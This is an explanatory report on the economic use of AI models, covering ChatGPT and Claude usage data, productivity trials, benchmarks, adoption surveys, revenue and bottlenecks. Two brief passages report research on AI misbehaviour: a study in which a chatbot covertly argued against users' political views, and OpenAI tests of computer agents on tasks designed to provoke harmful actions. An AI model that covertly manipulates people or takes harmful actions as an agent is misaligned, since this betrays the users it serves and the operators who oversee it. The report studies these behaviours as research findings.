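The largest public record covers ChatGPT. Each month, OpenAI samples 1 million messages that adults sent from personal accounts. A language model gives each message one of 23 labels, which OpenAI groups into seven topics. No person reads the messages. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) wrote the model's instructions for their study *How People Use ChatGPT*. In that study, the model also received part of the earlier conversation, because a message like "shorter, please" is unclear on its own.

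Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, compares the latest month with the first.

| Share of ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance (advice, tutoring, ideas) | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing (including editing, translating and summarising) | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, mathematics and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
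| Work-related messages on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

Roughly another fifth of messages seek information, according to Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*.

Chatterji and colleagues estimate that people sent 716 million work-related messages a day to ChatGPT in June 2025, up from 213 million in June 2024. Work-related messages fell from 47% to 27% of all messages over that period, but their number still rose because total messages grew almost sixfold.

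OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that the sample probably underrepresents business and technical use because it leaves out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's agent for programmers. The sample also leaves out people who don't let OpenAI train models on their messages, and these people may have the most confidential work.

Anthropic sorts conversations by what Claude produced. In June 2026, explanations were the most common output in its chat and office products, at 17% of conversations, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and technical work made up about a sixth. But Claude's users are unusually technical. About 30% of the regular users who answered Anthropic's survey worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American employees.

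A subject's measured share of ChatGPT use can double depending on how conversations are counted. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that a panel of Americans shared between July 2025 and June 2026. Health was the main subject of 10% of them, the largest share of any subject. Counting every conversation about health, including emotional support, raised the share to 22%. Epoch AI has published a ChatGPT Usage explorer, which uses metadata from 8.3 million messages, according to Elliot Stewart's *Epoch Brief* of October 2026. Metadata doesn't include the text of messages, so it can't show whether an answer was good.

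Counting conversations also gives a request for a joke the same weight as a day of programming. Among work conversations with Claude, a typical one that builds an app uses about 15 times as many tokens as one that produces an explanation.

Use can also widen without better models. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people send 50% more messages a day and have tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first four weeks. The second figure is weaker evidence, because a running total cannot fall. Anthropic (2026) found in March that experienced users also got successful answers more often, so part of an ability's value depends on the user's skill.

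### Dialogue

Dialogue is the ability to work out what someone wants, ask for missing information and adapt to the replies. Companies pay for it in customer service and sales, and individuals pay for tutors and advisers. Nearly all chatbot use is conversation of some kind, so measuring dialogue's share of use is informative only where the conversation itself is the product. In the 2025 study, about 10% of ChatGPT messages asked for tutoring or teaching and 1.9% concerned relationships or personal reflection. Emotional support made up a fifth of the health conversations in the Rutgers panel, or about 4% of all conversations.

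The best-known field study is now dated, because it tested a tool built on GPT-3. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support workers at a large company. The tool monitored their chats with customers and suggested replies. The company gave it to different workers at different times, so the study could compare those who had it with those who didn't have it yet. Workers with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced workers gained the most. The most skilled workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little.

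That tool could be useful long before a model could handle customers alone, because a worker could ignore a bad suggestion. Its value therefore grew gradually with the share of good suggestions. A company that removes the worker needs something closer to a threshold level of reliability, because nobody can stop the system from promising a refund that the company doesn't give.

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Charities already pay canvassers for this work, so the result is unusually direct evidence of economic value.

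AI persuasion seems to depend on people engaging with the argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), an experiment with 3,160 participants, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla had a chatbot covertly argue against people's views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. An advertiser who paid to slip a message into ordinary chats would probably get little for the money.

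### Drafting and editing

People use AI to write emails, reports and advertisements, but Chatterji and colleagues found that about two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT asked it to change the user's own text. Writing was the most common use of ChatGPT at work, making up 40% of work-related messages in June 2025. In Anthropic's June data, 20% of work conversations produced a document or report and another 7% an email. About four-fifths of the conversations that produced marketing copy or articles were for work, so marketing departments and publishers are likely customers.

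*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports a randomised trial in which the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks from their own occupations and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with access took 40% less time, and evaluators rated their work 18% higher.

The trial is strong evidence about short, self-contained texts, but the gain across a whole job is smaller. If a person spends a quarter of the week writing, cutting that time by 40% saves 10% of the week. The trial also measured evaluators' opinions of a press release, not whether it led to news coverage.

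Models have improved greatly since then, and in the MIT study experienced workers judged 60% of answers usable without edits. Users' own reports are weak evidence. In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 regular Claude users, 86% said it made them faster and 69% said it improved the quality of their work. But people who find Claude useless are unlikely to become regular users, and a trial with programmers showed that users can misjudge how much time they save.

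AI drafts fail when good writing depends on knowledge the model doesn't have. Respondents to Anthropic's survey most often named judgment, awareness of context and reasoning about the situation as things AI would never be able to do. Those with at least 15 years' experience put the share of their work that AI could do about ten percentage points lower than those in their first year did. The experienced workers may know things the model doesn't, such as what a client will object to, though pride may also explain their lower estimates.

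The value of AI drafting grew gradually. A writer can see most of the faults in a draft and keep the good parts, so even a mediocre draft may be worth having. Sending text without reading it requires a much more reliable model, and an apology to an important customer requires more reliability than a routine reminder does.

### Finding, summarising and translating text

Searching, analyzing, summarizing and translating all start from existing text. Lawyers, researchers and companies that sell abroad pay for AI that can do these tasks, while individuals mostly use it in place of a search engine. *ChatGPT is the most popular AI tool for people in the US* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which search was Americans' main use of AI. Analyses and summaries made up 6% of work conversations in Anthropic's June data. Translation was about as likely to be for work (42%) as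 for personal use (44%).

Models have become good at finding obscure facts. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 91.5% on BrowseComp, a test that requires persistent web searching. That is barely more than GPT-5.6 Sol's 90.4%, and the test has little room left to show progress.

Usage is a poor guide to accuracy here because people rarely check the answers. In the Rutgers panel, about one in 450 political conversations included a request for evidence, and about one in 280 mentioned a source from outside ChatGPT. When users disputed an answer, they restated an existing opinion 80% of the time. Some may have checked elsewhere without telling ChatGPT, so the true rate of checking is probably higher. Even so, wrong answers could persist for a long time in this kind of use without reducing demand.

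Whether a translation or summary is good enough depends on who receives it. An editor who reads both languages can correct a weak translation, so its value to the editor grew gradually as each improvement saved a little more time. A patient who can't read the original can't catch a wrong dose, so translated medical instructions have to be nearly perfect to be worth using unchecked, and their value to the patient should arrive suddenly when they reach that threshold. Web access also brought a step increase in models' usefulness for finding information, because a model relying only on its training can't know this morning's train times.

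### Calculation and data analysis

A language model can do a calculation by predicting each digit of the answer, as it predicts words, or by writing a short program for a computer to run. The computer does the arithmetic exactly, so the model only has to choose the right calculation.

The difference grows with the amount of arithmetic. Suppose a model gets 99.9% of additions right and must make 1,000 of them to total a column. If the errors are independent, the chance that the total has no errors in it is

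0.999^1,000 ≈ 37%

A program makes all 1,000 additions correctly in a fraction of a second, but if the model specified the wrong column, the total will be wrong.

Analysts, accountants and scientists pay for AI that can query and analyze data. Of the Claude conversations that produced database queries, 82% were for work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* describes a November 2026 study of 207,049 research sessions. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of those in Claude Code. Anthropic estimates that it takes up 27.6% of researchers' working time, so its share of Claude sessions is somewhat larger than its share of their work. Although data analysis was the most common use, the scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked having ideas and gathering data as more important to their results.

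Nobody seems to have run a trial of data analysis as informative as those for customer support and writing. Models still seem to need supervision, since Astra scored 40.9% and Sol 30.5% on OpenAI's own data science tasks. In Epoch AI's pilot experiment, Astra mistook its own faulty settings for a finding, which shows that an analysis can be wrong even when the arithmetic is right.

AI arithmetic became economically useful only once it was reliable enough, because few businesses want totals that are just usually right. Models would have taken a long time to become dependable on large tables by getting better at predicting digits, but letting them use a program to calculate removed most of these arithmetic errors at once. Models have improved more gradually at choosing what to calculate.

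### Reasoning through problems

Reasoning means working through several steps from what you know to a conclusion, as in diagnosing a fault, comparing two job offers or estimating whether a supplier will deliver on time. Individuals pay for it through subscriptions, and companies pay for advice that would otherwise take up an expert's time. Reasoning accounts for much of practical guidance, the largest topic on ChatGPT.

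OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) sorts work messages from nearly 100 countries into 165 activities. In the American data, making decisions was the most common activity, at 21.6% of work requests, according to Rijo's *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (2026). Requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year, while computer tasks fell to 6.7%.

Many people use AI for work outside their own occupation. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) found that 16.8% of ChatGPT users' work messages concerned tasks that traditionally belong to another occupation. Among work messages specific to an occupation, the share was 43.5%. An engineer who needs a marketing plan may find a mediocre one useful if the alternative is none. But the engineer is poorly placed to notice its flaws, so frequent use doesn't show that the advice is good.

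Forecasting allows a better test because events eventually show who was right. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won it before. In a separate comparison on questions from May to August, ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) describes this as a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025.

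Insurers and investors need forecasts, and a bot can answer far more questions than ten professionals. But questions in forecasting contests have clear answers that become known by a fixed date. A manager deciding whether to enter a new market must first work out which questions to ask, and may never learn how the other choice would have turned out. Weak results on Epoch AI's research tasks and METR's tests of judgment suggest that models do much worse when the problem is unclear.

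AI advice has probably gained value gradually, because a second opinion can help even if it is quite often wrong. Forecasting gained value much faster, with the 20-point gap nearly closing within a year. A buyer who tried the forecasting bots in 2025 and gave up on them could easily have missed the change.

### Programming

Programmers use AI to complete lines of code, explain existing programs, find bugs and write whole applications. They and their employers pay for it through subscriptions or by the token. In January 2026, Anthropic counted over 3,000 different work tasks on Claude.ai, its chat service. The ten most common made up 24% of conversations, and most of the common tasks related to code.

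Chatterji and colleagues found that only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned programming, compared with 33% of work-related conversations in an early study of Claude. The figures differ partly because the two products attract different people. Programmers have also been leaving chat windows. Anthropic reported in March that coding was moving from Claude.ai to more automated use through its programming interface. Someone who switches from ChatGPT to Codex no longer appears in OpenAI's sample of personal messages, so the fall in the share of technical requests from 13.5% to 4.6% is probably due as much to better tools as to other people's growing use of ChatGPT for everyday life.

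One trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR recruited 16 developers to work on large projects they already knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

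The developers in this trial knew their code unusually well, so they had less to gain from AI help and could spot more of its faults. Their slowdown doesn't mean that AI slowed all programmers in early 2025. But the trial is a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of the time they save, including those in Anthropic's survey.

METR then repeated the experiment with newer tools. In the raw data, developers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but neither result was certain enough to rule out zero effect. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models probably speed developers up materially, and by more than the raw data suggest, because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up.

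A simple case shows how much this could matter. Suppose AI saves 50% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 10% on the other half, for an average saving of 30%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks with large savings, the average among those left is

(50% + 10% + 10%) ÷ 3 ≈ 23%

Working on several tasks at once also makes the time spent on each task hard to measure. A developer who runs two agents side by side may finish two tasks in an hour. Each task took an hour by the clock, but the developer spent an average of only half an hour per task. METR now considers the old design unreliable and is looking for other measures, such as automated analysis of records of agents' work.

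Programming agents still fail on a substantial share of difficult work. Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, up from Sol's 37.3%, and 63.9% on OpenAI's internal database migrations, up from 42.7%. METR noted in March 2026 that many solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, would not be accepted into the real projects.

The value of suggested code grew gradually, because a programmer could accept a good line and reject a bad one. But a programmer who hands over a whole task has to understand and check code they didn't write, and METR's first trial suggests that this sometimes took experts more time than handing over the task saved. The change from a slowdown in early 2025 to a probable speed-up a year later is consistent with a threshold at which handing over whole tasks suddenly became worthwhile, as are the impressions of programmers like Willison at the end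 of 2025. However, two imprecise measurements a year apart can't distinguish a sudden change from a steady one.

### Operating a computer as an agent

An agent can use ordinary software much as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking, typing and checking what happened. Companies pay for agents to fill in forms, update customer records and move information between programs that don't connect to each other.

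*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. More than 10% of users managed at least three agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. These figures cover what people asked for, so they don't measure how often the agents succeeded.

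Tests suggest that success varies greatly. On OSWorld 2.0, which gives partial credit for tasks in ordinary computer programs, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. On AutomationBench, a test of office automation, Astra scored 41.4% and Sol 18.1%. Partial credit helps track progress, but an employer may get no benefit from a half-finished transfer of customer records and may have to pay someone to undo it.

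An agent that acts on its own can also do harm that a chatbot can't. OpenAI tested models on computer tasks it had chosen to provoke misbehaviour, and the rate of bad outcomes fell from 22.0% for Sol to 2.4% for Astra. Ordinary tasks should go wrong less often, but even rare mistakes matter. If an agent saves 20 minutes per task and a harmful mistake takes ten hours to repair, the agent is worth using only if it makes fewer than one such mistake in 30 tasks.

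The best evidence of benefit outside programming comes from Anthropic, which sells AI. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. The company as a whole also closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. The study didn't assign the tools at random, so some employees may have adopted them when they had more work to do. Supervision also takes time. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

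The volume of output is an especially poor measure of what agents achieve. Johnston and colleagues report that the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, but that employee surely did not do 13 times as much legal work.

Computer use is likely to become valuable one task at a time. How reliable it must be for each routine process depends on how much harm a mistake does and how easily someone can notice it. A company may therefore go years without benefiting from computer use in refund processing, then automate most of that work within months. Total use across thousands of such processes could still grow smoothly.

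### Images and speech

AI can produce pictures and video and interpret photographs, diagrams and screens. Advertisers, designers and shops pay for the pictures, and manufacturers can use image recognition to inspect products. Images and other media rose from 2.0% of ChatGPT messages in July 2024 to 8.8% in September 2026, the largest proportional increase of the topics in the table. But fewer than a quarter of the AI users in Pew's survey generated images, so a minority seems to account for most of this use.

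Much of the increase came in spring 2025, when OpenAI released a better image generator. Chatterji and colleagues found that image requests spiked and then fell back, but stayed well above their earlier level. The new generator seems to have crossed a threshold. Earlier ones could make striking pictures but had trouble putting legible words on a poster or changing one detail without altering the rest, and people often need to do these things. Novelty also contributed to the spike, so the lasting increase is the better sign of usefulness.

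Models have also become better at interpreting images. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate items on a crowded screen, Astra scored 92.7% and Sol 76.9%. Stewart reports that models have become much better at spotting mistakes in how people assemble IKEA furniture. But an attractive picture can hide bad work, as GPT-5.5's bathroom design did in the Remote Labor Index. There is little public evidence of how much time or money image tools save.

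Speech technology turns spoken words into text and text into a voice. Call centres, broadcasters and doctors who dictate notes pay for it. Usage records sort messages by subject, so it is hard to tell from them what share people speak aloud. The value of speech technology has grown gradually over decades, because a transcript with a few errors is still searchable. Speech recognition improved much faster with deep learning, but courts and other users who need every word right still have to check the result.

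### Physical work

Physical work, such as moving goods, assembling products, cooking and cleaning, is a very large part of the economy but almost absent from the usage records. Drivers, builders and kitchen staff are underrepresented in both Claude's sessions and Anthropic's survey. They may use AI to plan a job or write an invoice, but automating the physical work would require a robot.

In the most practical result so far, a humanoid robot running Google DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, according to *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026). This was a proof of concept, and the company chose a suitable task. If 96% is the success rate per part and a line handles 100 parts an hour, someone has to deal with about four failures an hour. That could be fine if the robot drops a part into the wrong box, but not if each failure stops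 the line.

General-purpose language models are less reliable at varied tasks. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had them control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. A simulation also leaves out worn parts, slippery floors and people who get in the way.

Ordinary industrial robots have been valuable for decades in places where everything is in a known position. Coping with changing surroundings is a newer ability, and a robot that manages it 61% of the time would be more trouble than help in most workplaces. The ability should therefore become valuable in steps, as robots become reliable enough for each kind of job, starting with repetitive jobs where failures do little harm. Robots are also expensive and have to be built, installed and maintained, so even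 a sudden improvement in the software would spread slowly.

### The abilities ranked by evidence

In this table, "strong" means that people already use the ability widely for work or pay for it, and that a trial or field study has measured a benefit.

| Ability | Evidence of economic use | Best support | Main weakness | How its value grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting and editing | Strong | Most common work use of ChatGPT in 2025; 40% less time in a randomised trial | The trial used short tasks and a 2023 model | Gradually |
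| Programming | Strong, but the size of the benefit is uncertain | Heavy paid use; a probable speed-up by early 2026 | The only precise result for experts is a slowdown in 2025 | Gradually for suggestions, probably at a threshold for whole tasks |
| Dialogue | Strong in customer support and fundraising | 15% more problems resolved per hour; nearly three times the effect of canvassers on donations | The support study tested an old model that assisted people | Gradually as an assistant |
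| Calculation and data analysis | Moderate | A third of researchers' Claude sessions | No comparable trial; models still choose wrong analyses | At a threshold, when models could run programs |
| Finding, summarising and translating | Moderate | About a fifth of ChatGPT messages seek information | Users rarely check the answers | Gradually, with a step when models could search the web |
| Reasoning through problems | Moderate | Leading work use in the United States; forecasts level with professionals | Poor results when the problem is unclear | Gradually for advice, quickly for forecasting |
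| Operating a computer | Moderate and growing | Fivefold growth in Codex users in six months | 41% on a test of office automation | At a separate threshold for each task |
| Images and speech | Moderate for use, weak for benefit | Images and other media are 8.8% of ChatGPT messages | Hardly any measurements of time or money saved | At a threshold for images, gradually for speech |
| Physical work in changing surroundings | Weak | 96% success in one factory proof of concept | 61% in varied simulated tasks | Still below the threshold for most jobs |

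## Adoption, revenue and productivity across the economy

Surveys of firms and workers mostly don't show AI changing the economy as abruptly as GPT-6 Astra changed the scores on ARC-AGI-3. Use at work has risen by a few percentage points at a time, and hardly any firms say that AI has changed how many people they employ. The leading AI companies' revenue, however, has grown several-fold every year.

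### Who uses AI, and how often

The US Census Bureau has asked firms about AI since September 2023. At first it asked whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said yes at the start and about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question to cover any business function, such as marketing or accounts, and the figure rose to about 18%. The new wording caused this increase, but it came just as programmers began to describe a sudden improvement in coding models, so someone who saw the graph without reading the notes could easily mistake it for a jump in adoption.

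AI adoption, as measured by the new question, has grown gradually. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17–20% of firms used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the share had reached 25% by December 2026, and over 60% among computing and publishing firms. Firms have also become better at predicting their own adoption. In 2023 they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed, citing a government working paper. In late 2025 just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were.

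The Census figure counts every firm once, whatever its size. Suppose that only one of ten firms uses AI, and that it has 55 employees while the other nine have 5 each. Then 10% of firms use AI, but 55% of employees work for a firm that does. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

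Employees report more use than firms do. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that in its regular poll of American employees, 53% said in August 2026 that they used AI in their role at least a few times a year. eMarketer's *Frequency of AI Use Among US Employees, Q2 2023-Q3 2025* (2025) reproduces the question, whose answers range from "daily" to "never". The earlier figures below come from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* (2025) and *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*.

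| Employees who use AI at work | Spring 2025 | August 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least a few times a year | 40% | 45% | 50% | 53% |
| At least a few times a week | 19% | 23% | 28% | 32% |
| Daily | 8% | 10% | 13% | 16% |

Daily use rose by three percentage points in the six months that included the late-2025 improvement in coding models, and by another three in the next six months. Programmers may have changed how they work that winter, but they are too small a share of employees to change the total much. In August 2026, daily use was 44% in technology, 29% in finance, 24% in professional services, and between 8% and 17% in other industries.

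One survey does show a fast change. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that the share of American adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. The rise is far larger than sampling error could explain in a survey of about 2,000 people. It doesn't contradict Gallup's results, because Edelman's survey includes personal use and people without jobs. Someone who uses AI every working day but never at weekends is a daily user in Gallup's data but falls short of Edelman's six-day cut-off. That cut-off also makes the measure sensitive, since a person who goes from five days a week to six becomes a near-daily user. It is hard to check whether the rise continued, because the top answer in the October poll, described in Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), is "5 or more days".

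The highest adoption figure comes from the consulting firm McKinsey. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, report that nearly nine in ten respondents work for organisations that regularly use AI in at least one function. They surveyed 1,719 people around the world in May and June, and more than a third work for organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue. Very few firms are that large, so the adoption figure is a poor guide to the typical firm.

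Profit is a much harder test. In the same survey, some 37% of respondents attribute at least some of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same as in 2025. Only 6% attribute 5% or more of profit to AI and call its value significant, and that share hasn't changed either. But profit can stay flat even if AI helps. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs by the same amount and competition forces them to lower their prices, customers get the benefit.

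### Revenue and prices

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. He estimates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing fast enough to increase eightfold in a year. He thinks the whole series still looks fairly straight on a logarithmic scale.

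The overall growth rate may have risen only because Anthropic, the faster-growing company, was becoming a larger part of the total. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. Suppose one company sells 10 units and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another sells 1 unit and grows tenfold. Together they grow 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Todd therefore wanted to see whether Anthropic would keep its old rate once it had caught up with OpenAI and had fewer of OpenAI's customers left to win.

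By October 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $65 billion and OpenAI's was $40 billion, according to Stewart. Six leading Chinese companies earned about $11 billion between them. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined $105 billion is large for such young businesses, but it is only about a thousandth of the more than $100 trillion the world economy produces each year, so it could grow fivefold without visibly affecting the total.

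Revenue grew while the price of any given AI ability fell sharply. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or thirteenfold a year. In January 2025 an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on an exam in advanced science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop. This drop was faster than average because prices fall fastest when an ability is new, at 66% a quarter. Two years later the rate of decline is 32% a quarter.

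A smooth fall in the price of AI can make a use worthwhile quite suddenly. If the price falls thirteenfold a year, a task that costs ten times what it is worth becomes worth doing in about 11 months. But this applies only to the AI's part of the cost. A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article objected that real work also involves retries, checks and a person who approves the result, and expected those costs to fall much more slowly. If a task takes $1 of computing and $20 of a person's time, a thirteenfold fall in the price of computing cuts the total by only 4%. Another reader pointed out that investors subsidise AI companies' losses, so part of the fall in price may be due to that subsidy instead of better technology.

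Customers' bills have not fallen in line with these prices. Michael Chui of McKinsey says companies' token use has grown faster than the cost per token has fallen. In Tinkoff and colleagues' survey, a fifth of respondents said running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.

### Productivity and jobs

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board conclude that AI has had only a small effect so far on national productivity, which is output per hour of work. American productivity growth has picked up recently, but they think the causes probably predate the spread of generative AI. They did most of the analysis in June 2026, so it can't reflect the models released since then.

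Workers are much more positive. In organisations that have adopted AI, 65% of employees told Gallup that it had improved their productivity, and 80% of the AI users in Tinkoff and colleagues' survey said the same. METR's first trial showed that such reports can be badly wrong, but even if these are right, national productivity figures might barely change. If AI saved 5% of working time for the 32% of employees who use it at least a few times a week, and nothing for anyone else, it would free 1.6% of all working hours. Spread over three years, that would add about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, which often varies by more than that for other reasons. It would add nothing if people spent the saved time on unneeded work.

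The employment figures are disputed. The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change, according to Tabarrok. The answers were almost the same two years earlier, and they differed little between large and small firms. The question may miss some effects, because a firm that lost customers to a competitor with better AI would probably not blame AI for its shrinking workforce.

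Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026). That averages about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers typically lay off more than a million people a month. The October figure was only about 1,200. Goldman's Sarah Dong nevertheless calls the effect on the labour market "increasingly visible", and points to marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology. Wilkins doubts that automation is the whole cause, because there is little evidence that AI has made workplaces more productive. The count could be too high, because companies may prefer to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or too low, because it leaves out jobs that firms quietly decide not to fill.

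Lichtenberg reports that data centre construction created 319,000 jobs over the same period. This may be AI's clearest effect on employment so far, though many of the jobs will end when the buildings are finished.

Managers have expected larger cuts than they made. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. In 2026, only 14% reported that it had, yet 39% expected a reduction in the following year. Goldman also expects the cuts to come later, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The bank's Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically waited for downturns to make layoffs due to automation. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives his estimate of how many workers could eventually be affected. If Briggs is right, years of gradual improvement in AI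 could lead to a sudden loss of jobs in the next recession. But until there is a recession, an absence of layoffs is equally consistent with AI replacing few people.

### Bottlenecks

A simple formula helps to explain why large gains on tasks produce small gains overall. If AI speeds up a share *s* of a job by a factor of *k*, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by

*1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/k)*

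If AI does half of a job ten times as fast, then *s* is 0.5 and *k* is 10. The job now takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast.

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20.0 |

If AI already does half of a job 10 times as fast as before, raising that to 100 times makes the whole job only 9% faster. A very large jump in capability can therefore have hardly any visible effect on the economy if it is in something AI could already do quickly. But removing a bottleneck can cause a sudden gain. If AI works 100 times as fast, increasing its share from 95% of the job to all of it raises the overall speed-up from about 17 times to 100 times.

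If a person spends a fifth of the job's original time checking the AI's half, the job takes 75% of the original time, and the speed-up drops from 1.8 to 1.3 times. The formula can also underestimate the gain, because it assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. An analyst who can make ten charts in the time one used to take may find the extra charts useful.

Some human steps remain because of liability. An auditor who signs a company's accounts is responsible for them no matter who drafted them, so the auditor has good reason to check a draft even if AI is usually right. Other steps remain because AI lacks context. Unwritten standards gave models trouble in Epoch AI's tests, and a firm that wants AI to follow its own must first spend time explaining them.

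Reorganising the work probably takes longest. In May 2026, only 14% of employees in organisations with AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there, according to Gallup. Tinkoff and colleagues found that nearly three-quarters of the few organisations with large profits from AI had fundamentally redesigned some of their work, compared with a quarter of the others. Redesign may produce the profits, or firms may redesign only where AI already works well. McKinsey sells advice on redesigning companies, so it has an interest in the first explanation.

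### Can adoption be fast?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor centre their argument in *AI as Normal Technology* on delays like these. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because the pace depends on how fast people, organisations and institutions change, however quickly the models improve. When factories first got electric motors, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. On this view, even a true jump in capability would reach the economy gradually.

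The surveys of firms mostly fit this argument, but electric motors are a poor comparison for software agents. A factory had to buy and install each motor, whereas a company can start using a better model the day it comes out, on computers it already owns. Agents can also work with software made for people. Nearly a third of respondents in Tinkoff and colleagues' survey said their organisations had decided against buying some software because coding agents could build it. Among organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, the share using agents at scale rose from 27% to 40% in a year, but it stayed at 22% among smaller ones.

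The supply of AI agents could also grow very quickly. According to Stewart, Jason Li of Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run about 30 to 170 million agents at once using frontier models. Running around the clock, these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. The estimate doesn't measure how much of that work would be useful, and it is unclear whether there will be demand for that many agents.

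Adoption inside AI companies is already extremely fast. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently been doubling about every month. That pace can't last long, because it would mean growth of about 4,000-fold in a year. The figure measures usage rather than output, and the researchers may have little reason to limit their use. But it shows that adoption can take months instead of decades when people understand the technology, have plenty of computing and need nobody's permission.

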